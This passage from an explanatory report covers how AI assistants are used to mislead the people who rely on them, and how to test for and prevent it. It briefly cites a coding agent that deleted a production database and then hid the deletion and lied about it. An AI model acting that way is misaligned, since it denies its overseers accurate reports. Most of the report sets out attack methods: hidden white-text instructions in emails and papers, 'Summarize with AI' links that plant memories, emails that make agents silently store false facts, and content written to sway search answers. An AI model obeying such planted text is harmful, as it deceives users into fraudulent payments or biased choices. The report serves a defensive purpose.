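# Human-agent trust exploitation: how AI assistants are used to deceive the people who rely on them, and how to test for it and prevent it

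## What trust exploitation is and who can shape an assistant's answer

Human-agent trust exploitation means using a person's reliance on an AI assistant to get them to do something that serves someone else. An assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer, summarise, recommend or act for a user. People call it an agent when it takes actions through other software, such as sending an email or paying a bill. Users see a finished answer or a request for approval but rarely the material that went into it, so anyone who can change that material can influence them without contacting them directly.

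The term "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" comes from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks released in December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a non-profit community. It is item ASI09 on the list. Over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and the review board included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), three of the people who led the work, summarize the risk in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as confident, polished explanations that mislead human supervisors into approving harmful actions.

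Sotiropoulos (2026) gives a fuller wording in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides based on a release-candidate version of the list. Attackers take advantage of people who trust an agent's output too much, using deception, emotional manipulation or "fake explainability" (a made-up account of how the agent reached its result) to get them to approve something unsafe or fraudulent. In his example, an office assistant reports that a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. The verification relied on a false entry that somebody had planted in the assistant's memory, and a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment.

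Several other items on the list describe how an attacker gets in, whether by hijacking the agent's goal, tampering with a tool it depends on, or poisoning its memory, as in the supplier case. ASI09 covers the last step, when a person accepts the output. This step matters because Sotiropoulos recommends human approval as one of the safeguards against the rest of the list, and that safeguard fails when the agent's summary misleads the person approving.

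An assistant can also mislead people without anyone directing it to. OWASP's older list for language-model applications covers false but credible output under "Misinformation". A model may also act on aims of its own, which falls under ASI10, "Rogue Agents". Sotiropoulos's example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and then, in the words of the company's chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". ASI10 also covers agents that an attacker has compromised, so it isn't limited to agents acting on their own aims. Snyk's *Human-agent trust exploitation*, a security vendor's training lesson, uses the term broadly, including unintentional abuse of trust and counting the agent itself as a possible manipulator.

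A narrower definition is more useful for finding the cause of a bad answer. In a case of exploitation, the answer would have been different without some party's text, payment or instructions, whereas an honest error would have occurred anyway. Influence alone is not exploitation, since a vendor's price page should affect a recommendation about that vendor's product. The party must also shift the answer towards its own interest (steering) and count on the user to take the result as the assistant's impartial work. OWASP refers to attackers, but an advertiser, a website owner or the company that runs the assistant can do the same thing by the same means.

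### How an answer comes together

Suppose the owner of a small joinery firm asks an assistant which accounting software to buy. Her question is one line long, but the text the model reads before it answers, called the context, may fill many pages, and she wrote almost none of it.

The operator, the company that built the product, supplies the system prompt, which opens the text with standing instructions that users normally do not see. The product's software then adds entries from memory, which are facts and preferences saved from earlier conversations, for example that she has four employees and dislikes subscriptions. Next come her question and anything she and the assistant have already written. If the model calls for a web search, the software adds passages from the pages it finds. If the model queries an outside service for current prices, the software adds the reply, called a tool result.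 Many tool results travel through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to services. The order of these steps varies by product. The model generates its answer from all this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text so far and on what the model learned when its provider trained it. The provider may or may not be the same company as the operator.

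Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the context as one continuous stream, which tags divide into ranked roles such as system, user and tool. The system prompt outranks the user's messages. The assistant should use tool output, which in their scheme includes web pages, as information and never follow instructions in it. If the joiner's assistant always followed this ranking, it could use facts about accounting software from a stranger's web page but would ignore any instructions there.

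### Why the model confuses instructions with data

The ranking does not hold reliably. In prompt injection, someone places text in content that the model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, yet the line can work as though the recruiter had typed it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

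His title refers to an older problem, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs it. A language model offers no such separation, because "there is only ever 'next token'", predicted from whatever came before. Developers can make an attack harder by marking passages as data or training the model to prioritize real instructions. But David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises designers to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

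Ye and colleagues measured the confusion inside the models by training small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity while it read identical web text under different role tags. Only the tags differed, so the probes could learn nothing else. When the researchers relabelled real users' messages as tool output, the probes still registered them as 76% to 88% user text and never more than 20% tool output. The models were identifying the source of the text by how it sounded. This also affected their behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time where the planted command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal measurements may not apply to larger ones.

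Planted sentences do not always take over an assistant. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except a small one, where they succeeded in 26% of attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications, the third year in a row, although fairly few incidents have been recorded.

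A third party can also influence an answer without giving the model instructions. A page that only praises one accounting package contains nothing for an injection filter to catch, and the model may repeat the praise because the search found nothing better. Ye and colleagues leave open whether an enthusiastic product page could also make the model's tone more enthusiastic, and so make it more likely to recommend a purchase.

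### Who controls each part of the context

| Entry point | Who controls it | What the user sees of it | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The provider | Nothing except its effect on answers | The provider |
| System prompt | The operator | Normally nothing | The operator |
| The user's message | The user, or a third party whose link fills it in | The text, if the user reads it | The user; the operator, which decides what links may fill in |
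| Memory | The user and the product's software, or a third party that plants an entry | In most assistants, a list in the settings | The user, by deleting entries; the operator, by checking them before saving |
| Retrieved pages | Website owners, and anyone who can post a comment or review there | Often a link, seldom the passage the model read | The website owner; the operator, by choosing or filtering sources |
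| Tool results | The outside service and those who supply or pay it | Usually just the assistant's account of them | The service; the operator, by choosing which tools to connect |

Advertising has no row because money can come in by several of them, or can buy a separate panel beside the answer.

Each row describes a way somebody could bias the reply to the joiner. A provider could train the model to favor the provider's own accounting package or a partner's. An operator could use the system prompt to make the assistant mention a sponsor's package first. If she reached the assistant through a "Summarize with AI" button on a vendor's blog, the link could have filled in a request she never wrote. A similar button, clicked weeks earlier, could have saved a memory entry calling the vendor a trusted source, which the assistant now treats as her own preference. A retrieved page could contain hidden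 instructions or a flattering comparison that the vendor wrote about itself. A price-lookup service could put the package that pays it the highest commission at the top of its results.

Companies already use the memory route. Over 60 days, Microsoft security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 real businesses, in links that appeared in email traffic. The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and the technique's success varied between assistants and over time.

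The joiner can correct two of the six rows, her message and her memory, and only if she thinks to look. The operator can do something about five, so it is the natural party to hold responsible for the context as a whole, but it may also be selling influence over the answer.

### Why people act on the answer

Control over an assistant's context matters more when people don't check its answers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when contrary evidence is at hand. Researchers knew of it in aviation, medicine and the military long before chatbots. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey explained it by how people divide their attention.

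*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that the bias leads to. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when the joiner buys a package that cannot run her payroll. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a fee the joiner must pay to export her records. A vendor can profit from either, but errors of omission are harder to catch because the answer contains no false statement to check.

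The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when they viewed AI more favourably, and also when a correction took extra work. For the joiner, that extra work might be a couple of days spent comparing accounting packages properly.

The form of the answer adds to this. Unlike a warning light, an assistant gives reasons in fluent prose, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* lists fluency as something that raises perceived credibility. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. Memory also makes the answer personal. A recommendation that mentions her four employees looks tailored to her firm, whatever decided the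 choice of product.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how far people will follow bad advice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to know, so its advice was nearly always wrong and following it could not be explained as sensible delegation. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment that also recorded confidence, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI was available, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

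Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the AI somewhat less, and accuracy among those with access to it rose to 17%. Participants with the same incentives but no AI reached 33%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do in search engines. With no money at stake, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

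These figures show how people treat an answer whose content someone else has decided, which is the joiner's situation if a vendor has got into the assistant's context. They don't measure how often assistants err, because the researchers arranged the errors. The joiner may also take more care over a purchase than people take over film trivia for ten cents. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people deferred to AI in a similar way in three experiments using reasoning puzzles, with 1,372 participants. Those with higher trust in AI deferred more.

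Other results suggest that users are cautious. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public made an identification, received AI advice, and could then change their answer. They switched to follow incorrect advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for West Point cadets. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. One plausible reason these participants were more cautious than those in the film experiments is that they had committed to an answer before the AI gave its own. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the AI's answer as one of the measures that reduce over-reliance.

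Deciding before seeing the AI's answer protects people unevenly. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis, people also began with their own diagnosis. When the AI contradicted it, they switched to the AI's suggestion in 148 trials and kept their own in 176, though switching was not necessarily a mistake. The joiner doesn't know which package to buy and has no first answer to defend, so she is more like the people with the film questions than like the cadets.

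## Checking summaries and saved memories for planted instructions

People ask for a summary to avoid reading the original, so they are unlikely to notice when the two disagree. A saved memory is even harder to monitor, because it can affect answers long after the user has forgotten the page or email it came from. A few simple checks can expose planted instructions in both summaries and memories, though each check misses some.

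### How invisible text changes a summary

The code behind an email or web page sets the color, size and position of each piece of text. A sender can use it to hide a sentence from the reader by making it white on a white background, shrinking it to nothing or moving it outside the window. The assistant usually reads either the code or the text extracted from it, and both contain the hidden sentence. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, the summary changes and the reader cannot see why.

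*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published in July, demonstrates an attack on Google's assistant that a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, a Mozilla program that pays for reports of AI security flaws. The attack used an email with a hidden instruction made to look as though it came from an administrator. The email had no links or attachments, so a spam filter would not flag it. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning to the end of the summary saying that the user's Gmail password had been compromised and giving a phone number to call. In a real attack, a fraudster would answer that number, and the victim would think Google had recommended the call.

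TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports that Google had seen no evidence of anyone using the method and was hardening its defenses. Figueroa adds that people had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that Google had already published countermeasures, yet the method still worked a year later. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) describes how Google now catalogs new attacks, generates variants of them, and runs simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs with each defense switched on and off. Gavish writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often a hidden line still gets through.

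Academic authors used the same trick in the same period. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, as Crouse (2025) reports in *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*. The papers had not yet been peer reviewed, and the instructions, in white text or a tiny font, were meant for reviewers who use an AI tool to do the review for them. The commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* counts 18 such papers and calls the practice a new form of research misconduct. One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules. A professor at Waseda University called it a counter against "lazy reviewers", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*.

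It isn't clear that any paper got a better review this way. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* relays a caution from the journal Nature that nobody knows how often AI reviewers act on such text. Information for Practice's *AI-enabled cheating points to 'Untenable' peer review system* (2025) mentions preliminary research in which hidden prompts were highly effective at inflating the scores in AI-written reviews. Both can be true, since testing the prompts doesn't measure how many reviewers paste a whole manuscript into a chatbot and submit the result.

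In 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used the same method to catch reviewers who uploaded papers to chatbots, which the conference bans because the papers are confidential. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, they hid text in the papers telling language models to use telltale phrases in the review. Critics say this erodes trust, but some scientists say it works. If it does, it is better evidence than the 2025 cases that hidden text changes what assistants write in ordinary use, because an odd phrase chosen in advance would seldom appear in a review by chance. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reported white-on-white text in a US court filing and compared it with an old trick for fooling search engines.

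*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common planted instructions are on the public web. The study searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases. A review of the matches confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses. Further cases from two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions, 87% of which were invisible to human visitors. The total is a minimum because the method misses disguised wording and languages other than English.

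Few of these instructions were meant to deceive the person reading a summary. The largest group was meant to make the model produce garbage, often to frustrate companies that scrape websites. Thousands more were meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to expose bots. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by getting the model to promote a product or cite the page as the authority on its subject. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Google found a similar mix in a scan it published in April 2026, including pranks, self-promotion, and a few crude attempts at theft and sabotage. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were. It counts some planted instructions as benign, such as those from website owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context.

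Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted instructions work. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions, in four formats, and asked for a summary each time, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when the page came as plain text and in 1.1% when it came with its code. The researchers explain that a model can tell from the code that a sentence is hidden, but without the code the sentence looks like ordinary content. Errors also account for part of the gap, since one in five runs with the code failed because the page was too long for the model.

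Small models followed the planted instruction most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs overall and flagged it in 25%. In six runs, a model flagged the instruction and still followed it. These rates are for fairly crude text, mostly aimed at scrapers. A fraudster who tests an email on the target's assistant before sending it should succeed more often.

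### Comparing the visible text with the full text

The first check relies on the fact that hidden text can change a summary of the whole email but not a summary of only the visible text.

Suppose the joiner from the accounting-software example receives an invoice from her timber supplier. On her screen the email asks for £1,840 for oak boards, due on 30 June and payable to the usual account. Her assistant's summary gives the same amount and date, then adds that the supplier has changed banks and that she should pay a new account ending in 4471. She can check it like this:

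1. She takes a screenshot of the email and asks for a summary of the image in a new conversation, with memory switched off. Copying the text would be a mistake here, because white text can come along with the rest.
2. She compares the facts in the two summaries and ignores differences in wording. Account numbers, phone numbers, deadlines, warnings and recommendations matter most. The change of bank appears in only one of them.
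3. She looks for the source of the difference. Most mail programs can show an email's original code, where she can search for 4471. Pasting the email into a plain-text editor also helps, because white text loses its color there and becomes readable.
4. She calls the supplier on the number from an earlier invoice before she pays anything.

If the account number is in the code but not on her screen, somebody hid it. If it is in neither, the assistant may have made it up or taken it from another email or a saved memory, which calls for the third check below.

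Two matching summaries are weak evidence that an email is clean, since a model may follow a hidden line on one run and ignore it on the next. If the line works on one run in twenty, ten runs would all miss it about 60% of the time. Searching for hidden text directly is more reliable, but it also turns up innocent cases, such as the preview text that newsletters often hide for the inbox to display.

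An operator can avoid much of this work by giving the model only the text that a person would see. Figueroa recommends this to Google, along with scanning finished summaries for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. Stripping out the code is not enough, because it leaves the hidden sentence in place and removes the evidence that it was hidden. The operator can test the result by hiding in a sample email a harmless instruction to use an unusual word in the summary, much as the NeurIPS organizers did.

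The comparison does not help when the false claim is visible, because both summaries will repeat it. For example, a fraudster can write that the bank details have changed, or a vendor can openly publish content written to sway answers. Some websites may also send AI visitors a different page from the one people see. Khodayari and colleagues note that their archive would not reveal this. The comparison also misses text that targets the assistant's memory without changing the summary.

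### How a link plants a memory

The simplest way to plant an instruction in an assistant's memory needs one click from the user. Most major assistants accept web addresses that contain a request, so a link can open the assistant with the request already filled in. Microsoft demonstrated how this feature can be abused in February 2026, using an invented website called ProductivityHub. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots from that demonstration.

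The owner of ProductivityHub puts a "Summarize with AI" button on an article. The button opens an assistant with a request already in the input field to summarize the article and remember the site as the best source of productivity advice. The assistant starts answering at once, so a visitor who clicks has little chance to read the request. She gets the summary she wanted, but her saved memories now include an entry under "Interests" that lists ProductivityHub as her preferred source.

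The request gets around the ranking of roles because it arrives as the user's own message, which the model is meant to follow.

The 31 companies whose links Microsoft found in email traffic came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of them sold security products. Many of the prompts were instructions to treat a site as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive ones put full marketing copy into the assistant's memory, including product features and selling points. Companies need little skill to do this because free tools generate the buttons and links. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

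Many of these sites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that once an assistant has saved a site as authoritative, it may also give extra weight to whatever strangers post there.

The study documents no losses. Its main example, a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after clicking such a button weeks earlier, is hypothetical. The researchers examined the links but not what each assistant did with them. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for the links since then.

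### How often planted memories work

Later studies tested a related route, in which an agent reads a poisoned email or document during its normal work. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent single emails to agents that manage a user's inbox. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a later conversation.

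Plain requests to save something without telling the user failed every time on agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then trained a model to write more effective emails by having it practice on an imitation agent they had built. They tried each email once on the target agent, with no feedback from it. When the agent was checking the inbox on a schedule, these emails succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked for the inbox check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

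The failure of plain requests in emails is weak evidence that they would fail in "Summarize with AI" links, because a link puts the request in the user's own message, while an email comes from a source the model has reason to distrust. Success rates also vary widely between models. In the scheduled checks, the plainest emailed request succeeded in 25% of cases on the older Sonnet 4.5 and 79% on Grok 4.1 Fast.

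An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it a command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email that says a colleague has a new address. The agent saves this as a fact, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four language models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted content and acted on it about 60% of the time.

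For comparison, the researchers also tried a standard injected command, which failed almost every time on three of the five systems. Those three still acted on false claims planted in their memories. The fraud in Sotiropoulos's supplier example could begin the same way, with a false entry that looks like routine office information. One system, ExpeL, acted on planted memories less often than the others, apparently because it treats memories as examples of past work and not as facts. But it obeyed the standard command 92% of the time.

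In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in one tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, and tailoring the text to a particular system raised the success rate by about 2% to 31%. They also tracked how planted content spreads. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, which becomes a second copy of the planted content. In their example, an email passes off an instruction to forward invoices as the user's own preference. Without memory, the agent might leak one invoice, but with memory it could forward every later one too.

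These experiments used test accounts and invented users, and the attackers in two of them worked hard to optimize their text. They show what a capable attacker could do to a chosen target. Ordinary users today are more likely to encounter marketing links, which have been counted, but there are no figures for how often they succeed. Ordinary users may later face attacks closer to those in the experiments. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in unrelated tasks.

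### Checking links and saved memories

The second check is to hover over a "Summarize with AI" button before clicking it, which shows the link's address. If the address belongs to an assistant and continues with "?q=" or "?prompt=" and a long string of text, the link contains a prewritten request. A request that only asks for a summary is no cause for alarm. The warning signs are words meant to affect later conversations, and Microsoft lists "remember", "trusted source", "authoritative source", "in future conversations" and "cite". A user who can't read the whole address can instead open the assistant separately and ask for a summary there.

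An organization can run the same check on every link its staff receive. Microsoft has published search queries that find such links in emails and Teams messages, and another that shows who clicked them. These keyword searches will miss links in which a company words its request differently, so finding none doesn't rule out a planted memory.

The third check covers anything that has already got in. Most assistants list their saved memories in the settings. In Microsoft 365 Copilot the list is under Personalization, where the user can delete single entries or turn the feature off. Three kinds of entry deserve suspicion:

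- a company, product or website described as preferred, trusted or best;
- payment details, contact details or forwarding rules;
- any preference that the user does not remember expressing.

The user should try to find out where each entry came from. Its date may match a conversation that began with a link or an email. If she can't find the origin, deleting the entry does little harm, since she can always tell the assistant again. She should then look for related entries, because planted content can leave copies. Finally, she can ask a question the entry might influence, once with memory on and once with it off. If the joiner's assistant recommends one accounting package only when memory is on, she should find out which entry is responsible.

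Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may reveal a planted entry, but it is the weakest of these checks because the explanation comes from the same model reading the same context. The assistant can also give a plausible reason unrelated to the real one.

Reviewing memories is harder with agents that run all day. Zhang and colleagues point out that some, such as OpenClaw, keep memories in text files that a person can read, while others use databases that were not designed for people to read. In either case, the memories accumulate until reading them all is impractical, so the operator has to do more of the reviewing.

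### What the technical defenses stop

Operators have four main ways to keep planted text out of answers and memories. Content separation means marking outside text as data, or training the model to ignore commands in it. Filtering means using a separate program to look for planted instructions before the model reads the text, or to look for suspicious behavior afterwards. Confirmation means the assistant shows the user a memory before saving it. Provenance labels record where each memory came from, so the software can treat a stranger's email differently from something the user typed.

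Companies combine these methods. Microsoft lists filtering, content separation and user control over memories among Copilot's safeguards. Google adds fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action and cleaning up links. Gavish says Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. Neither company promises a complete solution. Gavish writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve'", and The Decoder notes a similar admission by OpenAI.

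The two email studies tested several defenses against planted memories:

| Defense | How it works | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Filters emails before the model reads them | Missed 92% of the attack emails | Zhang and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filters emails before the model reads them | Caught none | Torres and colleagues |
| PromptArmor | Asks a language model to spot planted instructions | Caught 85% of commands but 6% of polite or factual versions | Torres and colleagues |
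| Meta-SecAlign | A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content | Still saved the false memory in 49% of cases | Zhang and colleagues |
| AgentDoG | Audits what the agent did | Missed 93% of attacks on one agent and 40% on another | Zhang and colleagues |
| Request for a report | The user asks the agent what it checked and did | Undetected attacks succeeded in 2% to 23% of cases | Zhang and colleagues |
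| AM-Sentry, strictest version | Scores each memory on source and risk, then screens it again before use | Attacks succeeded in under 12% of cases on three models and 20% on a fourth | Torres and colleagues |

PromptArmor recognized an attack by its commanding tone but missed the same attack in polite language, which helps explain why filters do badly. Neither filtering nor content separation establishes whether a claim is true, so a model that correctly treats an email as data can still record the email's claim that the supplier has a new bank account.

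Asking for a report is the easiest defense in the table to use, because the user only adds one sentence asking the agent to say what it checked and what actions it took. For GPT-5.4 on the OpenClaw agent, this cut successful hidden attacks from 75% to 2%. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, and the attack mostly failed because the agent's reply revealed it. Confirmation would show the user the same information before the agent saves anything, which is safer if she reads it. She needs to see the exact wording of the entry and its source, since a notice that says only "memory updated" would not have helped the visitor to ProductivityHub.

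Zhang and colleagues found that more polished agents make these attacks harder to notice, because their short, tidy answers leave out the agent's working steps, including the saving of a false memory. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, revealed most attacks without being asked, because it tended to include its working notes in its replies.

Provenance labels did best, but the details matter. In the middle version of AM-Sentry, a language model gives each candidate memory four scores between 0 and 1: origin *o*, trust *r*, type *t* and usefulness *u*. The software then calculates

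U = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* and V = *t*(1 − *o*)

and saves the memory only if U, its overall value, is above 0.4 and V, its risk, is below 0.6. An unknown sender's email has an origin score of 0.2 and an instruction has a type score of 1. An instruction from a stranger therefore has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it.

The software can still save a stranger's email with new bank details. If the model classes the email as contact information, its type score is 0.1 and its risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model also rates it as essential, its value is at least 0.6, even with zero trust, and the software saves it. That fits the results for this version, which still saved at least 70% of the planted memories on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

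The strictest version adds a separate test of whether a memory could change the agent's behavior, and rejects any that clearly could. It let in about 15% on three of the four models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that handled the longer checklist poorly. Screening each memory again before use brought the final rates down to those in the table. The agents could still recall real information almost as well. Torres and colleagues did not test the defense against attackers who knew about it and could write their emails to score well.

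The formula can also miss instructions planted through "Summarize with AI" links. It gives anything the user says an origin score of 1, which makes the risk zero whatever the text contains. A request filled in by a vendor's link reaches the assistant labeled as the user's own message, so a system that trusts the label would treat it as safe. To prevent this, the operator has to record whether the user typed the request or a link supplied it, and require confirmation before text from a link is saved as a memory.

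## Checking search answers for content written to sway them

A vendor can openly publish an article that ranks its own product first, and a check for hidden text won't catch it. The person checking has to find out who wrote the answer's sources and how much of the answer depends on each one.

### How an assistant picks its sources

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant answers a question using web search. The assistant rewrites the question as search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking program scores them, and the model writes one answer from the passages that remain. On an ordinary results page, a user might notice that the only results are obscure blogs and forum posts, but a fluent answer with a few links hides that warning sign.

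In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ten assistants 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites supplied 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, the assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu. About a quarter of Wenxin's citations went to Baidu's own sites, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on other assistants. Many popular sources also let almost anyone publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms behind frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or moderate barriers to both.

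Deep-research agents run dozens of searches to write a long report, but they often return to the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia entries and videos, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

### Why a few pages can decide an answer

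Thousands of pages compare accounting packages, so one more is unlikely to change what the joiner's assistant recommends. But if she asks which package can value a stock of part-used oak boards, there may be only two pages on it, and a vendor may have written both. Researchers use the term "data void" for a question on which the web has little or no reliable material.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how easily someone can fill a data void. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at a 2026 air show were all red, and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. The planted material appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Material from the 15 pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google never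 appeared, and without those pages the rate was 42%. Pages on a six-year-old site did best, with their material appearing in 78% of Gemini's answers about their claims.

Skeptical questions did little to keep the planted material out of answers. It got into 28% of answers to skeptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the assistant used the material, it expressed some doubt in 41% of answers to skeptical questions, compared with 16% of answers to neutral ones. These rates apply to people who already know the planted term or claim and ask about it, because the researchers assumed that somebody had mentioned it to them first.

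Existing material on a topic seems to offer some protection against planted articles. Liu and colleagues posted articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion question that people had already discussed widely. Eight of the ten assistants cited the articles on the invented concept within a week. Once an assistant had started citing the articles, 63% of its answers about the concept cited them, compared with 19% of answers to the opinion question. The articles' distinctive claims appeared in 32% of answers about the concept and 3.5% of answers to the opinion question. The topics differed in other ways too, so the amount of existing material may not explain the whole gap.

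Popular topics are still vulnerable if the attacker writes on a page that the assistant already reads. For example, an attacker who comments on a popular thread doesn't have to get a new page into the search results. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this without touching the live web by altering search results before they reached three open-source research agents. They added as few as 13 words to the snippet from one page. When the search returned that snippet, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the name it promoted. In one example, an agent recommended a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside real ones.

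### How generative engine optimization developed

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web content so that assistants are more likely to use or cite it. Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in a 2024 paper and tested edits such as adding statistics, quotations and references. According to Guerra and colleagues, adding references raised the presence of the fifth-ranked search result by up to 115%. The early tests used fixed sets of search results, so they didn't show whether an assistant would find the page.

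Two other papers from 2024 studied deliberate manipulation. Kumar and Lakkaraju got a model to rank a chosen product higher by adding crafted text to product pages in a catalog of fictitious coffee machines. Nestaas and colleagues wrote pages that led assistants to favor a chosen product over its rivals, an attack they called preference manipulation. They also pointed out that every seller has a reason to do this, and that answers get worse for everybody when all sellers do.

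Companies now sell generative engine optimization (GEO) as a service. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with entry prices in the English-language market ranging from $29 to $2,500 a month. They paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, and an hour later the assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated invented details from it. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed. Researchers are also automating the writing. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan and Sun, 2026) describes a system that learns which rewriting strategy suits each page by predicting how an assistant will respond.

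*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) describes how vendors try to prove their results. They ask an assistant about a product category before the campaign, when the client's brand does not appear, and again afterwards, when it does. This is weak evidence because the same assistant can name a brand in one run and omit it in the next.

Where content is published seems to matter more than how it is worded. Guerra and colleagues first compared pages that ChatGPT had retrieved or cited with pages it had passed over, and found that technical terms, statistics and references were all associated with a higher chance of citation. But in their main experiment, pages with these features did no better than pages without them. Only ten pages lacked the features, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The age and standing of the site made a very large difference. Liu and colleagues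 found something similar when they compared matched articles on often-cited platforms and elsewhere. On less-cited platforms, it took at least 20 posts for any sign of them to appear in an answer, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced none within a week.

### Telling good sourcing from fabrication

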